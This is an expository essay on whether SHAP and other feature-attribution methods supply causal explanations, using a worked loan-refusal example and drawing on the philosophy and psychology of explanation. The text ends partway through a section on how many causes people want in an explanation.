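# Whether feature-attribution methods supply the causal explanations people expect

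## How feature attributions and Shapley values are computed

A feature-attribution method gives each feature, or input, of a model a number for its contribution to one output. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model gave the application a low score, and the applicant asks why. The bank sends back a bar chart in which each bar stands for one item on the application, such as income or years in the current job. The bar's direction and length show whether that item raised or lowered the score, and by how much.

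According to a white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted that lenders explain why they refused credit, and merely pointing to an algorithm is not enough. The question is whether a bar chart of feature attributions explains the refusal any better. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a very common attribution method, and presented it as a help in understanding why a model makes a certain prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations of this type with what people expect from an explanation and found that they fall short. The two papers agree on the arithmetic, but some of its steps are choices that an applicant would never guess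 from the chart.

### Contributions and baselines

Feature contributions are easiest to compute for a model that adds up its inputs. Suppose a credit score includes 5 points for every year in the current job, an applicant has two years, and the average is six. Job tenure then contributes 5 × (2 − 6) = −20 points. Lundberg and Lee derive the same rule for any additive model with independent features, where a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value minus its mean.

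The −20 can only be interpreted relative to the average of six years. Compared with someone who started last month, the same applicant would get a positive number. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, include this comparison in their definition of an attribution, which takes a model, an input and a baseline input and returns one number per feature. They justify it by noting that people assign blame by implicitly comparing what happened with a situation where the cause is absent. For a model that recognises objects in pictures, they use an all-black image as the baseline. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, and SHAP uses the model's average output instead.

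Most models worth explaining multiply features together or apply thresholds as well as adding, so no feature has one fixed weight, and each attribution method needs a substitute for it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. They computed the gradient for every pixel of an image and ranked the pixels by its size.

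A gradient describes the model only near the input, so using it as an attribution can give badly wrong results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for the output even though nothing else could have produced it.

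*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which covers a wider neighbourhood around the input. LIME makes many copies of the input with parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the attributions. In one illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows a doctor that sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

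Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output.

The match follows from a property of integrated gradients called completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is especially desirable where people use the score itself as a quantity, as when an insurer sets a premium, and less important where only the top-ranked label matters.

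However, different attributions can satisfy completeness for the same prediction. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the entire increase to the smaller input, while the Shapley method attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, conceded that it was "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

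### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central concept of cooperative game theory and notes its use in economic and political models. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule, v, that assigns to each possible group of players the payoff they could obtain by working together. The empty group obtains nothing. The problem is how to divide the full group's payoff among its members.

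Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", a coalition being any group of players. To calculate it, let the players join one at a time and credit each with the change in payoff on joining. The credit depends on who is already there, since a player who adds a great deal to one group may add nothing to another. So repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

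φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the group of players who come before i in the order. The bracket is i's marginal contribution to P.

Several orders can put the same group P ahead of player i, so an equivalent formula combines those orders and sums over groups, giving each group the weight |P|! (n − |P| − 1)! / n!. This weight is the chance that exactly the members of P precede i in a random order. With three players, i comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second after a given one of the other players in a sixth. Shapley shares add up to the full group's payoff because the credits within each order do. Weighting every group equally would instead give the Banzhaf value, whose shares do not generally add up to that payoff.

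Besides completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, the Shapley value satisfies three axioms:

- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games become one by adding their payoffs, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

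The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the full payoff that satisfies all of these axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a game that pays 1 if every member of a certain team is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives players outside the team nothing, and symmetry and completeness split the 1 equally among the members. Every game is a sum of scaled team games, where each scaling factor can be positive or negative, so by additivity a player's share in the whole game is the sum of their shares in the scaled team games. Kumar and colleagues are among those who doubt that an explanation should have to obey additivity.

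### What the model's output counts as when features are missing

A model's features can be treated as the players and its prediction as the payoff. The Shapley formula requires a payoff for every group of features, including the group that contains only income, but a credit model has no output for an application with one field filled in. Someone therefore has to choose a value function, which defines what counts as the model's output when only some features have known or fixed values.

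There are several ways to define a model's output when only some feature values are known. One is to train a separate model on every subset of the features, which is laborious and arguably explains a different model each time. Another is to copy the missing values from a single reference case. The usual approach is to average the model's output over many possible values for the missing features. Researchers disagree about whether to draw these values from the missing features' overall distribution (a marginal value function) or from their distribution among cases that share the known values (a conditional one). The two are equivalent when the features are independent.

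Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. This makes the uniqueness theorem less impressive, because the axioms determine a single way to divide the payoffs once they are given, but do not determine how to define them.

### Two refused applicants

A small loan model with two yes/no features, high income and steady job, can illustrate the calculation. It gives a score of 80 if both features are present and 40 otherwise, and the lender approves applications that score 60 or more. Half the population has a high income, half has a steady job, and the features are independent, so a quarter has both. The mean score is therefore (1/4 × 80) + (3/4 × 40) = 50.

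Applicant A has neither a steady job nor a high income, and applicant B has only a steady job. Both score 40, so the lender refuses both. Each score is 10 points below the mean, and the attributions have to account for that difference.

The value function here averages the score over the features that are unknown. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant expects the mean score, 50. If they learn only that the applicant lacks a high income, they expect 40, because such applicants score 40 with or without a steady job. They also expect 40 if they learn only that the applicant lacks a steady job. If they learn only that the applicant has a steady job, they expect 60, halfway between the 80 of those who also have a high income and the 40 of those who do not. Someone who knows both features expects the actual score.

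With two features there are two orders:

| Applicant | Order | Income | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income, then job | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 40: 0 |
| A | job, then income | 40 to 40: 0 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| A | average | −5 | −5 |
| B | income, then job | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 40: 0 |
| B | job, then income | 60 to 40: −20 | 50 to 60: +10 |
| B | average | −15 | +5 |

For A, whichever feature comes first lowers the score by 10 points and the other changes nothing, so each averages −5. For B, the steady job adds 10 points if it comes first, and income then lowers the score by 20. If income comes first, it lowers the score by 10 and the job adds nothing, so the averages are −15 for income and +5 for the job. Completeness holds for both applicants, since −5 − 5 and −15 + 5 each equal −10. An applicant with both features, whom the lender approves, gets +15 for each, because the first feature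 adds 10 points and the second adds 20.

A and B have the same score and were both refused, but their charts look quite different. The calculation also doesn't use the cut-off of 60. The bars divide up the difference between an applicant's score and the mean score, so they would be the same if the lender approved everyone above 30.

The choice of the mean as the baseline does affect the attributions. Sarpong and Commey work through a model that multiplies two features, which is the same as the loan model except for scale. The approved applicant gets +20 for income and +20 for the job when compared with a person who has neither a high income nor a steady job. If the comparison is instead with a person who has a high income but no steady job, the applicant gets 0 for income and +40 for the job, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

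Averaging over orders matters because hiding one feature at a time, and measuring how the expected score changes, would not account for applicant A's refusal. If A's income is hidden, the score is still 40, because A has no steady job. If the job is hidden instead, the score is still 40, because A has no high income. Each feature would therefore get an attribution of zero.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, raised this objection to the general-purpose methods of their time with an even smaller example. The expression "1 OR 1" has the value 1. If either term is masked, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that masks one term at a time finds both irrelevant. They looked at every subset of terms instead. With both terms masked and all values equally likely, the chance of a 1 is three quarters. Knowing one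 or both terms raises that chance by a quarter, to certainty, and the two terms share the increase equally, an eighth each. A's refusal has the same form, because the lender refuses anyone who lacks a high income OR lacks a steady job. The two possible scores are 40 points apart, so each of A's bars is an eighth of 40, or 5 points, long.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also show another way to get the same numbers, which makes the splitting explicit. It starts with the effect of each feature alone. For A, each feature alone lowers the score by 10, but the two together also lower it by only 10, so a joint effect of +10 corrects for the overlap. Each feature gets half of it, and both come out at −5. For B, the separate effects are −10 for income and +10 for the job, but the total is −10, so the joint effect is −10. Adding half of that to each feature gives −15 for income and +5 for the job. They justify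 the equal shares on the grounds that the joint effect would not exist if any one of the features involved were missing.

### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians used the Shapley value before machine-learning researchers did. Kumar and colleagues trace the idea to Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, who proposed it for linear regression as a way to divide the variance that a model explains among its predictors. This measures a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the value to single predictions of any classifier, which is what a refused applicant would need. In an example from their introduction, a model gives a Titanic passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers overall. Being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class and being an adult lower her chance.

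Exact Shapley values require too much computation when a model has many features. Two features can be ordered in two ways, but twenty can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion, and even the formula over groups needs more than a million payoffs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this calculation by drawing orders at random and averaging over the sample. In the exact version of their method, they filled in missing features as though every value were equally likely, so that no feature started with an advantage.

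Lundberg and Lee unified these approaches in 2017 under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which now covers a family of methods and a software package. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. They then proved that, given a fixed rule for missing features, the Shapley values are the only terms that meet three conditions. The first, local accuracy, is their name for completeness. The second, missingness, requires that an absent feature get zero. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes in a way that raises the feature's marginal contributions or leaves them unchanged.

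LIME fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the input, and Lundberg and Lee used the proof to work out how to weight the copies so that the fit returns Shapley values. This method, Kernel SHAP, works with any model and needs fewer runs of it than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. A later algorithm, TreeSHAP, quickly computes exact values for models that consist of many decision trees. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses a conditional value function. To make the computation manageable, they proposed treating the features as independent, which turns the function into a marginal one. Researchers later disputed this choice, which had seemed like a technical shortcut.

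SHAP is now a default in much applied work. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists it first among common methods, ahead of LIME. Counts of its use come mainly from medicine and science rather than lending. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 papers, more than any other method. The runner-up, Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, appeared in 7. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP, and use rose markedly in 2025. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods for scientific discovery, 39 of them with SHAP, but "SHAP" was one of the search terms, which must have raised the share.

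## What philosophers say a why-question asks

A SHAP chart shows how far each item on an application moved the score from the average. But the refused applicant asked why, and philosophers have long disagreed about what people want to know when they ask that. Aristotle held that people can explain a thing only once they know its causes, as Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) recount in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*. Galileo, by contrast, dismissed the search for causes as fantasy, and the physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem judged theories only by how well they describe phenomena.

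The modern debate dates from 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts. Their proposal counts too many deductions as explanations. With the laws of optics and the position of the sun, we can deduce the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains why the tower is so tall. The obvious difference is that the tower causes the shadow, and most later accounts start from this difference.

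### Information about causes

David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) gives the simplest of these accounts, that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." That history contains everything the event depended on, everything those things depended on, and so on. In Lewis's example, a car crash depended on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car, but also on the driver's upbringing, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. People may argue over whether the tyre or the drink was "the" cause. Lewis thinks they can agree about the whole history and differ only over which part matters for their purposes, such as assigning blame or preventing the next crash.

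Explanatory information doesn't have to name a cause. Lewis imagines someone asking why a CIA man was there when "His Excellency" dropped dead, and hearing that it was a coincidence. This answer explains something because it rules out a plot. Similarly, an applicant who suspects that the bank counted her postcode against her gets part of an explanation when she learns that the model doesn't use postcodes.

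By this standard, nearly any true remark about how an event came about explains it a little. Lewis accepts this and holds that people can have more or less of an explanation but never all of it. An explanation can still be bad because it is false, says too little, repeats what the listener already knows, is too jumbled to follow, or covers a part of the event's history that the listener doesn't care about. A description of Melbourne's rail and tram network could have the same faults, so Lewis concludes that explanation needs no special theory of what suits a listener.

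### The same words, different questions

Bas van Fraassen (1980) took nearly the opposite view in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so what counts as an explanation depends partly on the questioner's situation. On his account, three things identify a why-question. The topic is the fact to explain, for instance that an electrical conductor is warped. The contrast class contains the topic and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation specifies what kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may wonder why it is warped rather than straight, or why this conductor is warped rather than the one beside it. They may want to know which events bent it, or what purpose the bend serves.

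"Why did the bank refuse me?" is just as ambiguous. The contrast case, the Q in "why P rather than Q?", might be that the bank approved the loan, that it offered a smaller one, or that it refused the neighbour instead. Each of these questions also has presuppositions, which van Fraassen defines as propositions that every direct answer implies. He calls a reply that denies one a correction. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her rather than her neighbour presupposes that the neighbour got the loan. If the neighbour didn't get it, the bank should correct her.

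Van Fraassen shows how much the relevance relation can change with a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a terrace. The owner, a chevalier, says that he built it in 1930 to commemorate Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since her birth. In his account, the height explains the shadow in the usual way. A maid later tells a guest another version, in which the shadow helps to explain the tower. She says that the chevalier murdered a lover on the spot and chose the height so that the shadow would cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love.

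Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that this freedom threatens to let anything explain anything. If the questioner's situation can supply any relevance relation, an astrologer can explain a refused loan by the position of Saturn. Van Fraassen could rule such relations out, but he would then have to admit that some theories are objectively better at explaining, apart from how well they fit the observations, and he wanted to avoid that. The objection seems right to me about relevance, but it doesn't affect his point about contrast. The questioner does choose the alternatives, and that choice changes which true answer they want.

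### The difference between P and Q

Lewis held that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains also drew him to Melbourne, but it would have drawn him to Oxford just as well, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford.

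Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) identifies a gap in this rule. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would be a cause of the Melbourne visit and would not have caused a visit to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Lipton instead proposed a difference condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. An invitation from Oxford would correspond to the one from Monash, so the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford sent none.

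His main example, in *Making a Difference*, is a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both name real causes, but they have different contrasts in mind. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought.

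A contrast also makes a question easier to answer. "What would have been different if there had been no famine?" has too many answers, because a famine can fail to happen in many ways. Comparing India with other drought-stricken countries holds the drought fixed and leaves fewer possible answers. Lipton makes the same point about a car that belches black smoke. The causes of the smoke include much of what keeps the engine running, so a mechanic who removed one of them might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking instead of running normally directs the mechanic to the fault.

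The difference condition works for applicant B, who has a steady job but a low income. Compared with an approved applicant who has both a steady job and a high income, B differs only in income, so income explains the refusal. Applicant A has neither, so A differs from the approved applicant in two ways. Lipton lists this among the problems he had not solved, because his model doesn't specify what an explanation requires when there are several differences, whether they push in the same direction or against each other.

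He also had no general account of which events "correspond". The mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls because the temperature rises, and this explanation doesn't require a second thermometer for comparison. Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* addresses the broader question of why so few of the things that didn't happen help to explain what did. This question often arises with credit refusals. For example, Applicant B lacked a high income, but also lacked a lottery win and a rich relative.

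### Observing a value and setting it

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to what would have happened if things had been different. On Woodward's account, an explanation relies on a generalisation that connects the outcome to the factors that explain it and still holds when someone intervenes to change those factors. The loan model's rule is such a generalisation because it still holds when someone enters different values.

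An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. It overrides whatever normally determines the variable, and it affects the outcome only by way of that variable. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, writes it as do(X = x). A small causal graph shows why this differs from merely observing that X = x:

home ownership ← income → repayment

Here income affects both whether people own a home and whether they repay loans, but owning a home has no effect on repayment. Suppose that half the population has a high income. Of these people, 80% own a home and 90% repay. Of the rest, 20% own a home and 50% repay. A lender who observes that an applicant owns a home can infer that the applicant probably has a high income, since 80% of owners do:

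P(repay | own) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Now suppose that a charity gives homes to people at random. Their ownership no longer reveals anything about their income, so half of them have a high income, as in the population as a whole:

P(repay | do(own)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from income to home ownership. The two calculations use the same repayment rates and differ only in how they weight the income groups. The observational calculation weights each group by its share of home owners, and the interventional one by its share of the population. Home ownership therefore predicts repayment without explaining it, because the association disappears when people are given houses regardless of income.

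One can also use Woodward's test to reply to the maid in van Fraassen's story. Making the tower taller would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not change the tower's height. If the maid's story is true, the chevalier's wish for a long shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height, but the shadow itself does not.

### When the but-for test fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* separates claims about particular events, such as a drought that caused a famine, from claims about variables, such as how a person's weight influences a scale's reading. Woodward's generalisations relate variables, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused them is asking about an event. Knowing that income influences the score is therefore not enough to answer their question.

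The usual test for a particular cause is whether the outcome would have occurred without it, all else equal. If not, the factor is called a but-for cause. B's low income is a but-for cause, because B would have scored 80 with a high income. The test fails for A, as hiding one feature at a time did, because either shortcoming is enough for a refusal by itself. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nothing about A caused the refusal.

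The test also fails when a cause has a backup. In an example from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his wife unlocks the car with her key just before he presses a remote control that would have unlocked it. Her key unlocked the car, but the car would have ended up unlocked without it. Michael Strevens (2007) observes in *Mackie Remixed* that a cause with a backup in one sense makes no difference to whether the effect occurs, and that defenders of the idea that causes make a difference have to find another sense in which it does.

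According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, decades of such cases have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual definition, and the most popular approach now uses structural equations, which specify how each variable in a model depends on others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these equations to define an actual cause. Miller summarises their definition in three conditions: the cause and the outcome both occurred, some change to the cause would have prevented the outcome, and the cause contains nothing superfluous.

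By itself, the condition about preventing the outcome is the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's full definition relaxes it by allowing other variables to be held at chosen values while the candidate cause changes. If we suppose that A had a steady job, a low income leads to refusal and a high one to approval, so the low income counts as a cause. The unsteady job counts as a cause by the same reasoning. Restrictions on these suppositions stop the definition from counting irrelevant factors. In the car example, if we hold fixed that the remote control didn't unlock anything, the car stays locked without the key, so the key is the cause.

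Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values. The key still passes this test. But A actually lacks a steady job, so changing A's income alone no longer reverses the refusal. In this version, the low income and the lack of a steady job together cause the refusal, and each is only part of the cause.

*Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach* (2018) combines the structural equations with Lipton's difference condition. It distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "why P but Q?", where Q happened in another case. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her is asking the first kind of question. If she asks why it refused her but approved her neighbour, the bank has two real applications to compare.

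### Finding causes and answering someone

Miller separates causal attribution, which identifies the causes of an event, from causal explanation, which also selects a few of them and conveys them to a person who wants to know. So even a perfect method for finding causes would not be enough to explain an event to someone. If Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot, her being hot is a cause no matter who asks. It is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door shut, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too.

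Social psychologists use "attribution" for the way people identify causes, and *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* points out that their usage blurs causing an event with causally explaining it. In feature attribution, the word means assigning a number to each input, and the name alone doesn't establish that the number measures a cause. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. If a bank tells applicant A that people without steady jobs often default, it has justified its policy, but A still doesn't know what the model did with the application.

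### What an answer needs

Lewis, Lipton and Woodward all want an answer to give information about what the outcome depended on, so a mere correlation is not enough. For Lewis, ruling out a suspected cause also counts. Van Fraassen gives context a larger role, but agrees with Lewis and Lipton that an answer to a contrastive question must favour what happened over the alternatives the questioner has in mind. If B asks why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, "Your income was too low" meets both requirements, while "You have a steady job" meets neither, even though the job is a genuine input to the model. Mattioli and colleagues report that the philosopher McDonnell has drawn similar lessons for explainable AI, namely that explanations should be contrastive, should focus on interventions people can act on, and work better when the causal dependence is robust.

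Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a contrast. Most of the writers Miller surveys think it does, even when the questioner leaves the contrast unspoken. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also discusses, hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and then want an unbroken chain of causes leading up to it. Lewis allows both kinds of question and shows that one can be answerable when the other is not. If a bank drew lots among borderline applicants, it could tell a loser how the draw came about, but not why she lost rather than won.

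The accounts also differ over how much general knowledge an answer needs. Lipton argued that one can give a cause without knowing any law, whereas Woodward requires a generalisation that still holds under intervention. This difference matters mainly for A. "Your income was too low" names a cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, but only part of a cause under Halpern's stricter version. Under Woodward's approach, the bank would state the rule, and A could work out from it that a higher income alone would not have changed the decision.

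## How people choose causes and explain them to each other

Philosophers ask what an explanation should contain, while psychologists have studied what people offer when they explain something and what satisfies them when they ask. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences because he thought that most designers of explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. He argues that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. His review reports four main findings:

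- People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why P happened rather than Q.
- People select. They name one or two causes out of many, and their biases affect the choice.
- People want causes more than probabilities. A statistical generalisation does little for them unless a cause comes with it.
- Explaining is social. The explainer passes on knowledge and fits it to what the listener seems to believe already.

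Miller cites an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon on categories of robots. People who had to explain why a robot belonged to its category mentioned fewer features than people who had to describe it, and they concentrated on those that set the category apart from the others. This fits Lipton's view that an explanation cites a difference between two cases.

### Imagining the event without the cause

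People have to recognise causes before they can choose among them. One way is to imagine whether the event would have happened without the candidate cause, which amounts to the but-for test. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of this in people's eye movements. They showed clips in which one billiard ball, A, hits another, B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. One group rated how far they agreed that A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. A second group rated whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. A third rated only the outcome, such as whether B had gone through the middle of the gate.

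Gerstenberg and colleagues recorded where people looked before the balls collided. In the group asked about causation, 23% of eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, although the question did not mention that path. The share was 22% in the group that had to think about the path, and 6% in the group that rated only the outcome.

A simple formula predicted the causal ratings:

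strength of C as a cause of e = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove C)

Here e is the actual outcome, S is what happened in the clip, and e′ is the outcome with C removed. The strength is the observer's confidence that the outcome would have been different without C. When B missed the gate and would clearly have missed it anyway, people said A had not prevented it from going in. When B had been heading straight for the gate, they agreed that A had prevented it, and when it was hard to tell, they gave ratings in between. The formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.92. How narrowly B actually went in or missed made no difference.

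The researchers kept only ten people in each group, choosing those with the most complete eye recordings from a pool of forty. But the gap between the groups is wide, and the formula worked best for the people who looked most often along the imagined path. Looks before the collision show people predicting what B would do without A, rather than reimagining an event that had already happened. Gerstenberg's *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment* presents a fuller model that also handles several candidate causes and fits people's ratings better than a rule based only on what happened.

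A loan application without an income is harder to picture than a table without ball A, which is why SHAP needs a value function.

### Why unusual causes stand out

Even a short story contains far more causes than anyone would mention. Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. The story comes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car as he heads home. In one version, Mr Jones has taken an unusual route to enjoy the view. In another, he has taken his normal route but left work early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change whatever was unusual, so they mentioned the route more often in the first version and the time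 he left more often in the second. When they imagined belonging to the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

Kahneman and Dale Miller developed this idea into norm theory in 1986. They proposed that people compare an event with the alternatives it brings to mind, and that the event seems abnormal if those alternatives come easily. Later experiments in Miller's review found other things that people readily mentally undo. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a man comes home too late to save his wife after several delays and a stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. McCloy and Byrne found that people were more likely to blame a delay on buying a burger than on more acceptable errands, such as visiting one's parents. If applicants think this way, one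 who recently quit a job may dwell on that rather than on her age, even if her age lowered her score more.

Hilton and Slugoski made abnormality the main criterion for selecting a cause. When people ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals are a better answer than oxygen in the atmosphere. Both were necessary for the explosion, but oxygen is present at every launch, while most shuttles have sound seals.

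Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, showed that this holds only for some causal structures. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is supposed to be there. Billy is supposed to be there in some versions and has orders to stay away in others. The detector needs two people in some versions, while in others one is enough. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment used events that were unusual rather than forbidden. Each experiment used four stories, and the averages were:

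| | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act (426 people) | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Permitted act | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unusual event (370 people) | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Usual event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Breaking a norm made a cause seem stronger when the outcome needed both causes, as Hilton and Slugoski would expect, but weaker when either cause was enough. The second result is a problem for the theory that people call something a cause because they blame someone for it, since Billy behaves worse when he disobeys, yet people see him as less of a cause.

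Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a formula. They suppose that people imagine some cases with the cause C and some without it, and more of whichever kind is more normal. In the cases without C, people check whether the outcome fails to occur, which measures how necessary C was. In the cases with C, they check whether the outcome occurs whatever else happens, which measures how sufficient C is:

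strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Let D be the other cause. If the outcome needs both causes, C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is the chance of D, so its strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(D). When P(D) is 0.5, C's strength is 0.95 if it occurs 10% of the time and 0.55 if it occurs 90% of the time. If either cause is enough, C's necessity is 0, because D would have produced the outcome anyway, and its sufficiency is 1. Its strength is P(C), so a common cause is stronger than a rare one.

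The formula also accounts for an older finding about a game that a player wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. People give the coin less credit for a win when that number is 11 than when it is 2.

Both structures occur in the loan model, because approval needs a high income and a steady job, while lacking either is enough for a refusal. Suppose only one person in ten had a high income and half still had a steady job. For an approved applicant, the formula gives 0.95 for income and 0.55 for the job. SHAP ranks them in the same order, at +27 and +11. For applicant A, who has neither, the formula gives 0.9 for the low income and 0.5 for the lack of a steady job. A's score of 40 is two points below the new mean of 42, and SHAP splits that difference equally, so each gets −1. People who judge as the formula predicts would blame A's low income more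 than the lack of a steady job, but the chart would show equal bars.

However, another measure with experimental support agrees with the chart. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. B's low income has full responsibility for the refusal, since nothing else has to change. Each of A's shortcomings gets one half, because the other would have to be removed first. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this measure on teams whose members each counted the triangles in a picture and won or lost together. According to Miller, it predicted how people assigned responsibility better than either a plain but-for test or a rule based on how far off each player's count was.

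Researchers also disagree about why norms matter. Samland and Waldmann told participants that a professor and an assistant each took one of the last pens from a cupboard, though only assistants had permission. Participants rated the professor's part in the shortage more than three times as high as the assistant's. Hilton takes such results to mean that people hear "cause" as "responsible". Icard and colleagues accept that blame may play some part, since breaking a rule made less difference in their one story with a good outcome.

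Follow-up studies have mostly supported their formula. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* tested 1,008 participants and confirmed two more of its predictions. *Statistical norm effects in casual cognition* also favoured it over a rival account, but found that it no longer mattered how usual an action was once the outcome depended partly on chance. The loan model applies a fixed rule, so the formula might describe how people explain its refusals. It may be less accurate for how they explain whether a borrower eventually defaults, since that depends partly on chance.

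### One cause or several

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested how many causes people want in an explanation, using invented diseases on an alien planet so that participants could not rely on what they knew about real ones. An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two others cause one symptom each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

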